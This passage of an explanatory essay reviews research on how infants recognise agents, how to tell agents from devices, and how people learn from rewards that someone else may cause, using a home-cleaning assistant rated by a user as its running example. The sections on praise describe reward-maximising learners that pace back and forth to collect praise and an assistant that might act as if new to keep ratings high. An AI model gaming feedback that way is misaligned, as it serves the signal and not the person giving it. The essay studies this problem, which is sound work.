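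Infants of the same age seemed to understand less about helping. A different group of 24 infants watched a green square repeatedly clear the yellow circle's way. They then looked about equally long whether the square removed an obstacle that was in the circle's way or one that wasn't. Infants may therefore recognise that somebody has a goal before they recognise that somebody is acting on another's behalf. Ana's ratings are closer to acting on another's behalf, since she gives them to influence what the assistant does.

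Gergely and Csibra call the underlying expectation the teleological stance. Infants who take this stance relate an action to an end state and the physical obstacles in the way, and they treat the end state as a goal only if the action is an efficient way to reach it. In *What should a robot learn from an infant?*, a talk to robotics researchers, Gergely stresses that this doesn't require infants to attribute beliefs or desires to anyone. Csibra describes the stance as a bias in how infants interpret events. A machine with only this bias would notice that Ana was heading for the sofa, but the bias wouldn't lead it to think about how she felt.

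### An object that answers, and a hand that nobody saw

A thing's responses can also identify it as an agent. In *Whose gaze will infants follow?*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested 83 twelve-month-olds, most of them with a dog-sized lump of brown fur. For some infants, the lump beeped whenever they made a sound and flashed its lights whenever they moved. For others, it beeped and flashed the same number of times and at the same rate, but regardless of what they did. After a minute, the lump turned 45 degrees towards one of two lamps, and the experimenters counted how often the infant looked that way.

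The score is the number of looks in the direction of the turn minus the number in the other direction, so an infant looking around at random would average zero. Johnson and colleagues excluded three infants from this analysis.

| What the infant faced | Infants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who responded | 15 | 1.62 |
| A lump with a face that responded | 13 | 1.54 |
| A faceless lump that responded | 20 | 1.35 |
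| A lump with a face that didn't respond | 13 | 1.18 |
| A faceless lump that didn't respond | 19 | −0.46 |

Only the last score could easily have arisen by chance. Either a face or a pattern of responses was enough on its own, and a real person did no better than a furry object with both. Beier and Carey (2013) note that the infants had never seen the object before, so they had to judge it from what it looked like and what it did in that minute.

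Brooks and Meltzoff (2002) describe a simpler interpretation of gaze following, in which a turning head pulls the infant's attention to one side. That fits poorly here, because infants didn't follow the faceless, unresponsive lump when it turned in the same way. Infants might instead have learned that interesting things tend to appear where their parents turn, but that doesn't explain why they would apply this to a responsive faceless lump unless they already grouped it with people. Johnson and colleagues accept that their results don't settle what the infants were thinking. They add that adults described the object in mental terms under the same conditions, with remarks like "Maybe it wanted me to talk to it."

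Experimenters hidden by a curtain turned the lump with a handle. In *Secret Agents* (2005), Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey tested whether infants would infer a hidden person like this. Forty twelve-month-olds first handled a beanbag, so that they knew it didn't move by itself. Then they watched it fly over a wall onto a small stage, thrown by an experimenter they couldn't see. Half of the infants then saw a human hand appear from one side of the stage, and the other half saw a toy train. Infants who saw the hand looked for an average of 8.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side to the beanbag, and 6.1 seconds when it came from the same side. Those who saw the train looked about as long in both cases (7.7 and 7.6 seconds).

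In a second experiment, 16 infants watched a furry puppet jump about by itself and then saw it fly over the wall. They didn't look longer when the hand came from the opposite side. A third experiment repeated the beanbag test with 40 ten-month-olds, who looked for 10.5 seconds at a hand on the wrong side and 8.4 seconds at one on the right side. Half of them had only seen the beanbag lying still and had never touched it, which made no difference. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, summarises this research as showing that infants make the inference by 7 to 10 months.

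This finding comes closest to what a theory-of-mind prior would have to do. The infant sees only an object and expects to find an agent that moved it, much as the assistant should see a 9 and think of Ana. But the infants stopped expecting a hand once they had another explanation for the movement. An assistant that had seen the screen change by itself during a power cut might likewise stop looking for a person behind the numbers. We also don't know why a hand seemed a better explanation than a train. Saxe and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: hands are the right shape for throwing, infants often see hands move things, or infants think of hands as having goals. Only the last reason involves anything like a mind. Other experiments, in which somebody may be hidden behind a reward, test the idea more directly.

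### What a longer look can show

Familiarity could also explain infants' looking times. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) repeated a well-known experiment in which infants seem surprised when a rotating screen passes through a solid block. They showed 52 infants aged five and a half months a rotating screen with no block, either 3 or 7 times, and then the original test events. The infants who had seen fewer repetitions were more likely to prefer the familiar rotation. Bogartz and colleagues concluded that the infants were responding to how familiar each event was, not to whether it was possible.

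A simple preference for novelty can't explain the jumping-circle result, because the infants looked longer at the movement they already knew. A preference for the familiar could, but the second group had seen the same jump and showed no preference. The train is a similar control in the beanbag study. It rules out the idea that infants just expect moving things to come from one side. These findings therefore depend heavily on their control groups. A preference for familiar events is harder to rule out in the beanbag study, because fewer than half of the twelve-month-olds in its first experiment lost interest before the limit of ten repetitions.

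Different measures can also give conflicting results. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* describes an experiment in which nine-month-olds watched a non-human agent move to one of two targets. After the targets changed places, the infants' looking times matched Woodward's result. But their eye movements before the agent arrived showed that they tended to expect it at the old location. They may have understood the agent's goal after seeing it act, without using that goal to predict where it would go.

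Imitation offers some independent support. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. Most infants later used their foreheads too if her hands had been free, but only a minority did if she had been holding a blanket around her shoulders with both hands. The infants seem to have understood that she used her head in the second case because her hands were busy.

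The serious replication problems concern beliefs. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds look towards the place where a person with a false belief will search. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, failed to reproduce this with 48 children and again with 78. Two of the original researchers then worked on *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), which tested 160 children with the original films and found no evidence that they anticipated the action at all. By contrast, many laboratories have repeated Woodward's finding. The evidence that infants recognize agents is therefore stronger than the evidence that young children understand false beliefs. The assistant would need to understand false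 beliefs to see that its lie had fooled Ana.

### Inborn or learned early

Some preference for agents is present almost from birth. According to *When shapes are more than shapes*, a review of research on animated figures, babies a couple of days old turn towards simple shapes that start moving by themselves or change speed. But newborns might be drawn to such shapes without expecting anything of them.

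The evidence is mixed on whether infants need to be able to reach for things before they can understand other people's reaching. Three-month-olds, who can't yet pick things up unaided, look equally long at both of Woodward's test events. The usual pattern appears between three and five months, which fits the idea that infants understand reaching by doing it. Yet Woo's experiments indicate that, at least in some situations, infants can infer the goal of a reach before they can reach for things themselves. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals* describes a closer link between performing and understanding actions with two steps. Older infants, but not younger ones, realise that somebody who opens a box wants the toy inside, and infants learn to perform such actions over a similar period.

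Kiraly (2003) contrasts a narrow view, that infants first find goals only in familiar actions such as grasping, with a wide view, that any object can have a goal if it behaves in the right way. Kiraly found that young infants could attribute a goal to an unfamiliar hand movement if it had a striking effect. *Goal attribution without agency cues* (1999) takes the wide view further, arguing that infants begin with a principle about efficient action rather than a list of agents' features. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* reports a result that fits this argument well. Infants of six to eight months looked longer at a reach that needlessly moved other objects out of the way than at an arm that curved around an obstacle in a way no real arm could. If they had learned what to expect only from watching arms, the impossible reach should have surprised them more.

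*Teleological Reasoning in 4-Month-Old Infants* measured infants' pupils while they watched one person feed another. The infants responded to irrational feeding, such as bringing food to the back of a hand, at least when a barrier was present. Infants can learn a lot in a few months, so this result leaves open whether they were born with this sensitivity or acquired it from watching people act efficiently.

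If infants learn to recognise agents from a few months of experience, a machine with a good general learning method might do so too, and its designers could concentrate on giving it suitable experience. If evolution supplies part of the ability, studying infants tells us less about whether a machine could manage without that part. A machine might still learn it in other ways, for instance from the vast amount people have written about one another.

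### Weighing an agent against a device

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) propose a way to calculate whether a system is an agent or a device. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between predicting a system from physics, as we can with a falling stone, and predicting it by assuming it has beliefs and desires, which is usually easier for a person. They define a device as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, and an agent as a system that pursues a goal, though it may make mistakes.

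Let *M*_d be the average probability that the possible devices give to the observed behaviour, and *M*_g the average probability that the possible agents give to it, with each device or goal weighted by its prior. If we start with even odds, then

*P*(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_d + *M*_g).

For example, crumbs fall one at a time to the left or right of a robot vacuum in Ana's hallway, and the vacuum moves one step towards each one. Its eight moves are right, left, left, right, right, left, left, right.

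Let there be two possible goals, to reach the crumbs or to reach a charging dock at the far right. We don't know how often the vacuum makes mistakes, so we average over every possible rate. With two moves to choose from, a particular sequence of *T* moves, *k* of which suit the goal, then has probability

1 / ((*T* + 1) × *C*(*T*, *k*)),

where *C*(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *T*. All eight moves suit the crumb goal, which gives 1/9. Only four suit the dock goal, which gives 1/(9 × 70), or 1/630. The average, *M*_g, is about 0.056.

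For the devices, we can use rules that choose the next move from the last one. The same formula applies after a right move and after a left move, with *k* now counting moves to the right. If the vacuum moved right just before the first crumb fell, its four moves after right moves were two rights and two lefts, and so were its four moves after left moves. Each case gives 1/(5 × 6), and multiplying the two gives an *M*_d of 1/900, or about 0.0011. The probability that the vacuum is an agent is 0.056/(0.056 + 0.0011), or about 98 per cent.

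Now suppose the devices can detect which side the crumb is on. The rule "crumb on the right, go right; crumb on the left, go left" fits perfectly, and each situation gives 1/5. *M*_d rises to 1/25, and the probability of an agent falls to 58 per cent. It falls because the observer considered better devices, even though the vacuum behaved the same way. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and describe the probability as subjective.

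The full method was tested on a triangle that could move in four directions in a small maze with four coloured balloons. The devices were rules based on the last move and whatever was directly ahead.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 940 to 1 |
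| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 steps away | agent | about 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back to another. The agent explanation did much better than the device explanation if it allowed the goal to change, but worse if it assumed a single goal throughout. Similarly, if Ana wanted dusting in spring and silence in summer, an assistant that assumed her wishes were fixed might find her easier to explain as a machine.

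If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a complete planner with a goal written into it, so the agent explanation can beat the device explanation only by a limited margin. One remedy is to give a lower prior to programs that need a lot of computing time.

The method can also attribute goals to systems that don't plan ahead. Orseau and colleagues discuss the part of the Go program AlphaGo that maps each board position straight to a move, without looking ahead. Describing it as a device would take a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words. A high score therefore doesn't show that a system has the feelings that the experience explanation requires.

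### A thermostat, a chatbot and Ana's screen

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents by cause and effect. Roughly, an agent is a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects on the world. Orseau and colleagues' test needs only a record of behaviour, but this one depends on what the system would do in altered circumstances, and finding that out usually takes an experiment or some knowledge of how the system works. Applying the two tests to the everyday cases below relies partly on inference.

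A thermostat is a borderline case for the first test because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions of it, as in the second version of the vacuum example. To apply the causal test, we could rewire the house so that the heating switch turns on the air conditioning. An ordinary thermostat would keep turning on the air conditioning as the room got colder, so it isn't an agent by itself. Its manufacturer would fix the fault, so the thermostat and manufacturer together might count as an agent.

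A scripted chatbot could pass the first test as an agent if it had enough replies. A simple one on a pharmacy's website might reply "I'm sorry to hear that" to any message containing the word "sneezing". It would offer sympathy even if Ana wrote that her sneezing had stopped, and a few mistakes like this favour the device explanation. But a script with ten thousand well-chosen replies, like the Go program, might be easier to describe as having a goal, in this case comforting people. The causal test would still show that it is a device, because it would keep offering sympathy even if sympathy started to make customers angry. The people who wrote the script would probably change it, but the script would not change itself. Prompt response, one of the infants' cues, would be little help here because the chatbot replies promptly to whatever Ana says. Adults make similar mistakes, and some researchers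 think that people are generally too quick to detect agents.

For Ana's screen, the answer depends on what the assistant can observe. If it sees her enter the ratings, it can fully explain the screen as a simple device that displays the last entry. If it sees only the rooms and the numbers, it has to explain why a clean bedroom gets a 9 one day and a 5 the next, when the vacuum woke her. A person with preferences may then be the simpler explanation. Orseau and colleagues assume that the observer already knows the system's boundaries and inputs, but the assistant would have to work these out.

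The causal test gives it a way to do so. The assistant could skip the next day's vacuuming whenever the screen showed a 9. The screen alone would go on displaying whatever it received, but Ana would soon notice that high ratings led to dusty rooms and might stop giving them. That change would be evidence of an agent behind the screen, though the test would leave Ana with dusty rooms in the meantime. It wouldn't refute the file explanation, because an assistant that cares only about the number in the file can accept that Ana usually puts it there.

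## How people learn from rewards that someone else may have caused

Ana's assistant may know that there is an agent behind the ratings and still not know what to learn from them. It should dust better if she gives a 2 because the shelves are dusty, but carry on as before if she gives it because she slept badly. To study how people handle this problem, psychologists have used a game in which an unseen character sometimes decides the outcome.

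### A bandit in the gold mine

*Causal Inference About Good and Bad Outcomes* (Dorfman, Bhui and colleagues, 2019) reports two experiments, with 80 and 255 people, in which hidden agents sometimes produced good, bad or random outcomes. *Causal Inference Gates Corticostriatal Learning* (Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version of the game. Players imagine they are mining for gold in the Wild West. On each turn they choose one of two mines and find either gold, which earns them a small bonus, or rocks, which cost them money. Without interference, one mine yields gold 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. In some territories, a bandit swaps the gold for rocks on 30 per cent of turns, whichever mine the player picks. In others, a tycoon leaves extra gold just as often. Players know which territory they are in and how often the agent acts, but not whether it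 acted on a given turn.

Suppose a player in bandit territory chooses the better mine and finds rocks. The bandit produces rocks on 30% of turns, and the mine produces them on 21% (0.7 × 0.3). The probability that the rocks came from the bandit is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.21), or about 0.59, and the probability that they came from the mine is about 0.41.

The researchers' model puts this second probability, written *ψ*, into a standard learning rule:

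new estimate = old estimate + *α* × (*r* − old estimate) × *ψ*.

Here *r* is the outcome, *α* is the learning rate, and the difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is how far the outcome was from what the player expected. If gold counts as 1 and rocks as 0, the estimate is the player's guess at how often the mine itself produces gold. Suppose the estimate is 0.7 and the learning rate is 0.2. Without *ψ*, finding rocks would lower the estimate to 0.56. With *ψ*, the estimate falls only to 0.64, less than half as much.

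The weight depends on the territory, the outcome and the mine:

| What the player finds | Weight *ψ* if the mine pays 70% | Weight *ψ* if the mine pays 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in bandit territory | 1 | 1 |
| Rocks in bandit territory | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Gold in tycoon territory | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Rocks in tycoon territory | 1 | 1 |

Gold found in bandit territory gets full weight in learning about a mine, because the bandit never leaves gold. Rocks found there get more weight when they come from the poorer mine, because it is more likely to have produced them itself.

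Over many turns, this weighting corrects for the bandit. The better mine yields gold on only 49 per cent of turns in his territory, so a learner that ignored him would settle on an estimate of around 0.49. The weighted estimate settles around 0.7, the mine's true rate, because at that point the full increases after gold balance the reduced decreases after rocks.

The people in the 2019 experiments learned in roughly this way. They learned less from bad outcomes when the hidden agent tended to cause them, and less from good outcomes when it tended to cause those. A general tendency to pay more attention to good outcomes, or to bad ones, would not explain both results. Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues later reanalyzed the data from the 255 people and found that they stuck with a mine more often after a loss they blamed on the agent than after one they blamed on their own choice. The difference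 was reliable but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### Children who blame the robber and learn as if he weren't there

Alexandra Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *The rational use of causal inference to guide reinforcement learning strengthens with age*, gave a similar game to 90 people aged 7 to 25. (The magic box study is by a different Cohen, Michael.) The two mines yielded gold 80 and 20 per cent of the time. Each player spent 50 turns in each of three territories, where a robber left rocks, a millionaire left gold, or a sheriff left one or the other at random. The agents again acted on 30 per cent of turns, but this time players knew only that the number was small. At these rates, when the better mine in robber territory produced rocks, the probability that the robber had left them was 0.68.

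After every turn, the players said whether they thought the agent had caused the outcome. At all ages, they mostly blamed the robber for rocks and credited the millionaire with gold. Younger players attributed more outcomes to the agents overall, and adolescents attributed the fewest. This age difference was clearest for good outcomes.

The researchers then asked which of seven learning models best predicted the players' choices. Three of the models ignored the hidden agents. The other four weighted each prediction error as described above, but differed in how they estimated the agent's activity. The last column below gives the probability that the winning model was the most common one in its age group, allowing for chance:

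| Age | Best model | What it does about the agents | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–12 | One learning rate | ignores them | 0.98 |
| 13–17 | Adaptive Bayesian | works out from the outcomes how often they act | 0.89 |
| 18–25 | Empirical Bayesian | uses how often the player said they had acted | 0.75 |

So a typical child could say that the robber had taken the gold and still judge the mine to be worse. The children's successes fit this account, because they learned best in the millionaire's territory, where someone who ignores the agents rarely gets misleading rocks from the better mine.

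Each age group had only 30 people, and other models fitted some children better. Cohen, Nussenbaum and colleagues also suggest that the children may have given little weight to their guesses about the agents because they were unsure of them. A version of the game in which players could see the agent act would help settle this.

An assistant could have the same gap between explaining and learning. It might correctly report that Ana gave a 2 because her sister had upset her, but still vacuum less the next day if that explanation had no effect on how it learned from the 2. A theory-of-mind prior would have to change how the assistant learns from ratings, not just get it to talk about them in terms of people's feelings.

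### Two kinds of prediction error in the brain

Dorfman, Tomov and colleagues scanned the brains of 31 young adults playing the bandit and tycoon game to test whether the brain represents the prediction error weighted by *ψ*, the plain prediction error, or both. The striatum, a structure deep in the brain, is known to respond to prediction errors. Activity in its lower front part matched the plain error better, while activity in an upper part further back matched the weighted error. The anterior insula and the inferior frontal gyrus were more active when the model assigned more responsibility to the player's own choice.

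This could mean that the brain tracks how surprising a reward was separately from how much it should change the person's behavior. If so, a machine could be built similarly, with one signal for the reward it received and another for what it can learn from that reward about its own actions.

However, the evidence for two separate signals is fairly weak. The plain and weighted errors were closely correlated (0.81), and when the researchers included both in one analysis, neither was clearly linked to activity in any brain region. The game also couldn't separate a prediction error from simply winning or losing. A further analysis suggested that information about responsibility travels from the insula to the upper striatum, but the researchers note that their method can't establish cause and effect.

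### When blaming somebody else is a mistake

The weighting rule helps only if the learner is right about the agent. Suppose Ana's assistant believes that on 30 per cent of days her mood alone makes her give a low rating. If this belief is true, and the assistant's cleaning earns a high rating on 70 per cent of the other days, it will see high ratings on 49 per cent of all days and correctly work out that its cleaning is good enough 70 per cent of the time.

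Now suppose Ana's moods never affect her ratings, and the cleaning is good enough only 49 per cent of the time. The assistant sees the same ratings, applies the same rule and again estimates 70 per cent. It would go on cleaning badly and blame the low ratings on her moods. More ratings wouldn't correct this mistake, because both situations produce high ratings equally often. The assistant would need other evidence, such as whether she was cheerful on the days she gave it a 2.

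People tend to hold others responsible for losses more readily than for gains, which psychologists call a self-serving bias. The adults in the scanner judged the agent this way across all the territories. An assistant that shared this bias would take credit for a reward of 9 but attribute a reward of 2 to something else. The mining game did have a bandit, but people also blame agents for misfortunes that nobody caused.

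The experimenters in these studies tell players before the game begins that the hidden bandit only steals and the hidden tycoon only gives. Players don't have to work out that these agents exist or consider what they believe or feel. The studies therefore show that people can use an agent to explain a reward, but they don't test whether people explain rewards by somebody's experiences. Even ordinary judgements about who helped whom take more reasoning than these games require. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg model those judgements by combining an inference about what a person intended with a calculation of what difference the person's action made.

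The bandit also ignores what the player does, whereas Ana usually rates the assistant's work. *The hidden agent of decision making*, a blog post about the developmental study, compares the bandit to a mean teacher, whose bad marks a student should partly ignore. A fair teacher also causes the student's marks, but the student should pay closer attention to them because the teacher gives them to inform the student.

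### Praise as a message

Ho and colleagues (2017) argue that people do best to treat praise and punishment as information. Their argument rests on a distinction between reward and value. Honey is rewarding in itself, while opening the jar has value because it leads to the honey. A learner can treat praise as what they call reward feedback, something to collect like the honey, or as value feedback, a sign that the learner is opening the right jar.

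The difference between working for praise and treating it as a sign of progress is clearest when the praise stops. In one example, a toddler called Maria is struggling to open a box. Her mother smiles and encourages her, then has to leave. If Maria was trying only for the encouragement, she now has no reason to continue. If she took it to mean that she was on the right track, she will keep going and will probably get the box open.

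A learner can also take on the teacher's goal. If a father praises his daughter for sharing her toys, she might conclude that sharing leads to something she already wants, such as friends, or she might come to enjoy sharing for its own sake. Either way, she has to infer what her father means to teach, because the same praise is consistent with many lessons. If Ana went away for a month and stopped giving ratings, an assistant that cleaned only to earn them would have no reason to continue, but one that had learned from them that dust makes her ill would have the bedroom clean when she came home.

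This argument concerns how a learner should treat praise. *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?* provides some evidence of how people do treat it. The paper found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but imposes no loss on the offender to work as well as one that imposes a loss. In some situations, they prefer the punishment without the loss.

### Training a dog that collects praise

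If people use praise to communicate, a learner that tries to collect as much praise as possible should go wrong. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this with a virtual dog on a grid of nine squares. The dog had to follow a path into a house in four steps without entering the garden. After each step, a participant gave it feedback ranging from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (1), with scolding and praise in between.

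A typical teacher might give 0.5 for each of the three steps along the path and 1 for entering the house. A dog that goes straight in collects 2.5. If it first steps back and forth three times, it earns another 0.5 each time it returns, for a total of 4. A patient dog that expected the day to go on forever would never go in. The teacher could prevent this by taking away 0.5 for each backward step, or by giving nearly all the reward for entering the house.

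The researchers call such a loop a positive reward cycle. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated 24 separate moves, and 36 of the people created at least one cycle. A six-step loop through the garden and back to the start earned the dog an average of 1.2 points. People created cycles about as often with shocks and biscuits as with scolding and praise.

In three later experiments, with 180 people each, participants trained a learner that responded to their feedback. Some learners chose whatever earned the most feedback over time. Others used Bayes' rule to infer from the feedback which of many possible policies for the whole grid the participant wanted.

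Participants taught both kinds to stay on the path. They could also teach the inferring learners to go into the house, but they usually failed with the reward-maximising ones, which paced up and down to collect praise. Learners that were better at maximising reward were generally harder to teach. Simulated teachers succeeded with every learner by punishing backward steps and giving a large reward at the house, so the task was possible. But people didn't reduce their praise for steps along the path when the learners paced. The results were similar in the last experiment, which replaced the dog with a four-year-old boy on his way to the bathroom.

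In another experiment, the dog improved on a fixed schedule regardless of what participants did. After it had performed perfectly for seven days in a row, participants were praising it so much less that the six-step loop no longer reliably yielded a net positive reward, though they still praised each correct step a little.

These results are good evidence that people don't plan their praise as a system of incentives, but weaker evidence that they expect the learner to infer what they are thinking. When Ho and colleagues sorted the teachers in the first experiment by style, 15 rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the communication account predicts. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, which neither account predicted.

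A learner can also do well with such teachers without knowing they exist. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, show that a simple version of the inferring learner is mathematically equivalent to a reward-maximiser that ignores future rewards. This learner keeps a running total of the feedback for each action in each square and picks the action with the highest total. They also recruited 791 people to teach dogs on a strip of four tiles. People taught reward-maximising dogs fairly efficiently when the dogs learned quickly and cared little about future rewards, though still more slowly than an ideal teacher. The pacing dog's problem is therefore that it plans ahead to collect more praise. A short-sighted learner avoids this problem, much as short-sightedness kept one of the REALab agents away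 from the blocks most of the time, but it won't work out why Ana wants the bedroom clean.

Assumptions about the teacher can also slow learning. One inferring learner began with every policy equally likely, while another assumed that the teacher considered each square good, bad or neutral. The second learner at first tended to treat the path itself as the goal, because people praised it for being there, and in the first of the three experiments participants had less success teaching it the whole task. A bias toward explaining ratings by what Ana wants could likewise leave the assistant worse off than no bias, at least for a while, if the assistant started with the wrong idea of what people like her tend to want.

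What praise means also depends on what the teacher thinks of the learner. Ho and colleagues describe earlier research in which people took praise as a good sign when they believed the teacher didn't know how able they were. When they believed the teacher did know, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one, perhaps because it is discouraging when someone who knows you well congratulates you on something easy. Ana might give her assistant a 9 for finding the vacuum in its first week, and a 5 for the same thing a year later. An assistant that treated her ratings as messages would conclude that she now expects more of it, while one that tried to maximize them would have a reason to keep acting as if it were new.

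## Seeing minds where there are none

Some rewards don't come from a person. If a dust sensor in Ana's bedroom jammed and sent a low score, an assistant that favours explanations involving people might wonder whom it had upset. This would be over-attribution, which means inferring a mind where there is none, or a richer mental state than someone has. The assistant could posit an agent that doesn't exist, such as a secret inspector who scores its dusting. It could attribute a mind to a real object and conclude that the sensor is annoyed. Or it could read too much into a real person's mind and conclude from a 5 that Ana resents it, when she only pressed the wrong key.

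A theory-of-mind prior makes all these mistakes more likely, because the learner needs less evidence to accept explanations that involve minds. Whether the prior is worthwhile depends on how harmful the mistakes are compared with overlooking somebody who is really there. Some psychologists have argued that people evolved to err on the side of seeing too many agents, but experiments have given the idea little support.

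### The cost of overlooking somebody

In 1980, the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie proposed that religious belief is a by-product of a tendency to mistake ambiguous things for human-like agents. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019) recounts how the idea developed. Guthrie thought that people try a human explanation first because other people matter most to them. The psychologist Justin Barrett widened the idea to agents of every kind, including predators, and named the supposed mechanism the hypersensitive agency detection device (many writers now say "hyperactive"). He expected it to be most active when people are hunting or fear being hunted. *Religion and Morality* describes a broader version that also covers traces of agents, such as patterns with no clear physical cause. That version is closer to the assistant's situation, since a number in a file is at most a trace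 of somebody.

The evolutionary argument is based on the unequal consequences of two errors. A walker who mistakes a stick for a snake wastes a little energy jumping back, but one who makes the opposite mistake may die. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, generalise this into error management theory, which holds that if one kind of error was repeatedly worse for our ancestors than the other, natural selection should have favoured a bias toward the less serious one.

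Let *p* be the probability that an agent is present, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of a miss. Acting as if there is an agent costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average, and acting as if there isn't costs *p* × *M*. It is therefore cheaper to assume an agent when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Assume an agent if its probability is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
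| 3 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.1 |
| 99 | 0.01 |

*The Subtleties of Error Management* (McKay and Efferson, 2010) derives a version of this threshold that allows for erratic choices, and notes that small differences in how bad the two errors are account for most of the change in the threshold. Making a miss three times as bad as a false alarm lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25, and any further increase can lower it by at most another 0.25.

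Caution can be worthwhile even when the evidence suggests there is no danger. In Haselton and Nettle's example, there are nine sticks for every snake. If missing a snake is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, a walker should jump back even from something that looks five times more like a stick than a snake.

The walker doesn't need to believe anything false to behave like this. Suppose her threshold for jumping back is 1 per cent, and she knows that 2 per cent of the long, dark objects on the path are snakes. She will jump back from every one and be wrong 98 per cent of the time, though her beliefs are accurate. McKay and Efferson use a similar example to argue that jumpy behaviour is poor evidence of distorted beliefs. In their view, error management theory adds something new only if people have a limited ability to form accurate beliefs, so that a distorted belief can be a useful way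 to produce cautious behaviour.

This distinction matters for a theory-of-mind prior, which changes what the learner believes. If engineers only want the assistant to be careful not to overlook people, they could leave its probabilities unchanged and increase the penalty for doing so.

### Looking for an oversensitive detector

If people have a detector like the one Barrett described, fear should make them detect agents that aren't there. *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device* (Maij, van Schie and van Elk, 2019) reports six experiments that tested this with 233 people. Participants looked for a walking figure among moving dots, listened for a voice in white noise, or judged whether shapes on a screen were moving intentionally. The researchers tried to frighten them with threatening pictures, horror music or a virtual walk through a dark basement.

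None of this increased false detections. When participants looked for walkers or listened for voices, they leaned toward answering that nobody was there, and louder noise made them less willing to report a voice. With the moving shapes, however, participants saw intention in 96 per cent of the videos designed to show it and 10 per cent of those showing mechanical movement, but also in 55 per cent of those in which the shapes moved at random. This suggests a slight bias toward seeing a purpose in things that are plainly visible, though the music didn't strengthen it.

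The pictures and music had nothing to do with the agents people were looking for, which might explain why they had no effect. In *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024) made the agents themselves the threat. They sent people into a foggy virtual forest for five minutes and told them to press a button whenever they detected one of the beings that lived there, although there were none. They told one group that the beings were hostile and the other that they were neutral, and gave both groups the same idea of how many to expect.

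In the final sample of 199 people, those expecting hostile beings pressed the button 4.89 times on average, compared with 3.08 times for the others. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.060), but a further test couldn't rule out a meaningful effect. More anxious participants reported more beings, though their anxiety may have either caused the false detections or resulted from them.

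In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) found that a prompt intended to activate the supposed agency-detection bias had no detectable effect on people's choices. Changing the actual costs of errors did affect their choices, as we would expect if people can be cautious without distorting their beliefs.

### Expecting company

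Andersen explains false detections through predictive processing, without a special device. In this theory, the brain combines expectations with evidence from the senses, roughly according to Bayes' rule. When the evidence is poor, expectations count for more. People should therefore detect imaginary agents mainly when they expect agents and can't see or hear well.

An earlier experiment, whose design the 2024 forest study used, supports this. Szymanek and colleagues report that participants who expected many beings in an empty virtual forest detected more of them than participants who expected few. Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, found a similar effect with walking figures made of dots. They told some participants that 75 per cent of the displays contained a walker and told others 25 per cent, but the true figure was always 50 per cent. Of the 74 participants,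 those with high expectations were more willing to report a walker, especially in the noisiest displays. Noise alone made people more likely to answer that there was no walker. The effect of expectations disappeared among the 26 participants who had guessed the purpose of the study, so people may be able to discount an expectation once they suspect somebody planted it.

Telling people to expect a walker is rather like giving a learner a theory-of-mind prior. It made them more likely to find an agent, and the effect was largest when the evidence was weakest. Low expectations, however, could make people miss walkers who were there. By analogy, the prior would do little harm if the assistant could watch Ana enter her ratings. It would cause more mistakes if the assistant saw only the numbers, but that is also when the designers would most want it to take her into account.

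### Explaining events by minds

Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, argue that belief in supernatural agents comes from the search for explanations rather than from an oversensitive agent detector. On their view, explaining a drought by an angry god is different from mistaking a shape in the fog for a person. People correct themselves about a quarter of a second after seeing a face in a cloud, and even small children know that a lifelike doll isn't alive. Yet people also attribute wishes to the weather, which doesn't look like an agent. Willard and Russell-Wilks think this takes effort, and that people do it when something important happens and they know of no simpler cause. People tend to drop such explanations when science offers better ones.

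Willard and Russell-Wilks draw on the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, who use three factors to explain anthropomorphism, the tendency to give human traits to things that aren't human. People know more about human minds than about most other causes, they want to understand and predict what happens around them, and they look for company when they are lonely. The assistant needn't be lonely, but it could know a lot about people, need to predict its rewards, and know little about how the dust sensor works. Explaining the sensor to it might therefore prevent more mistakes than weakening its bias. Similarly, the infants who watched a puppet jump about by itself stopped looking for a hidden hand.

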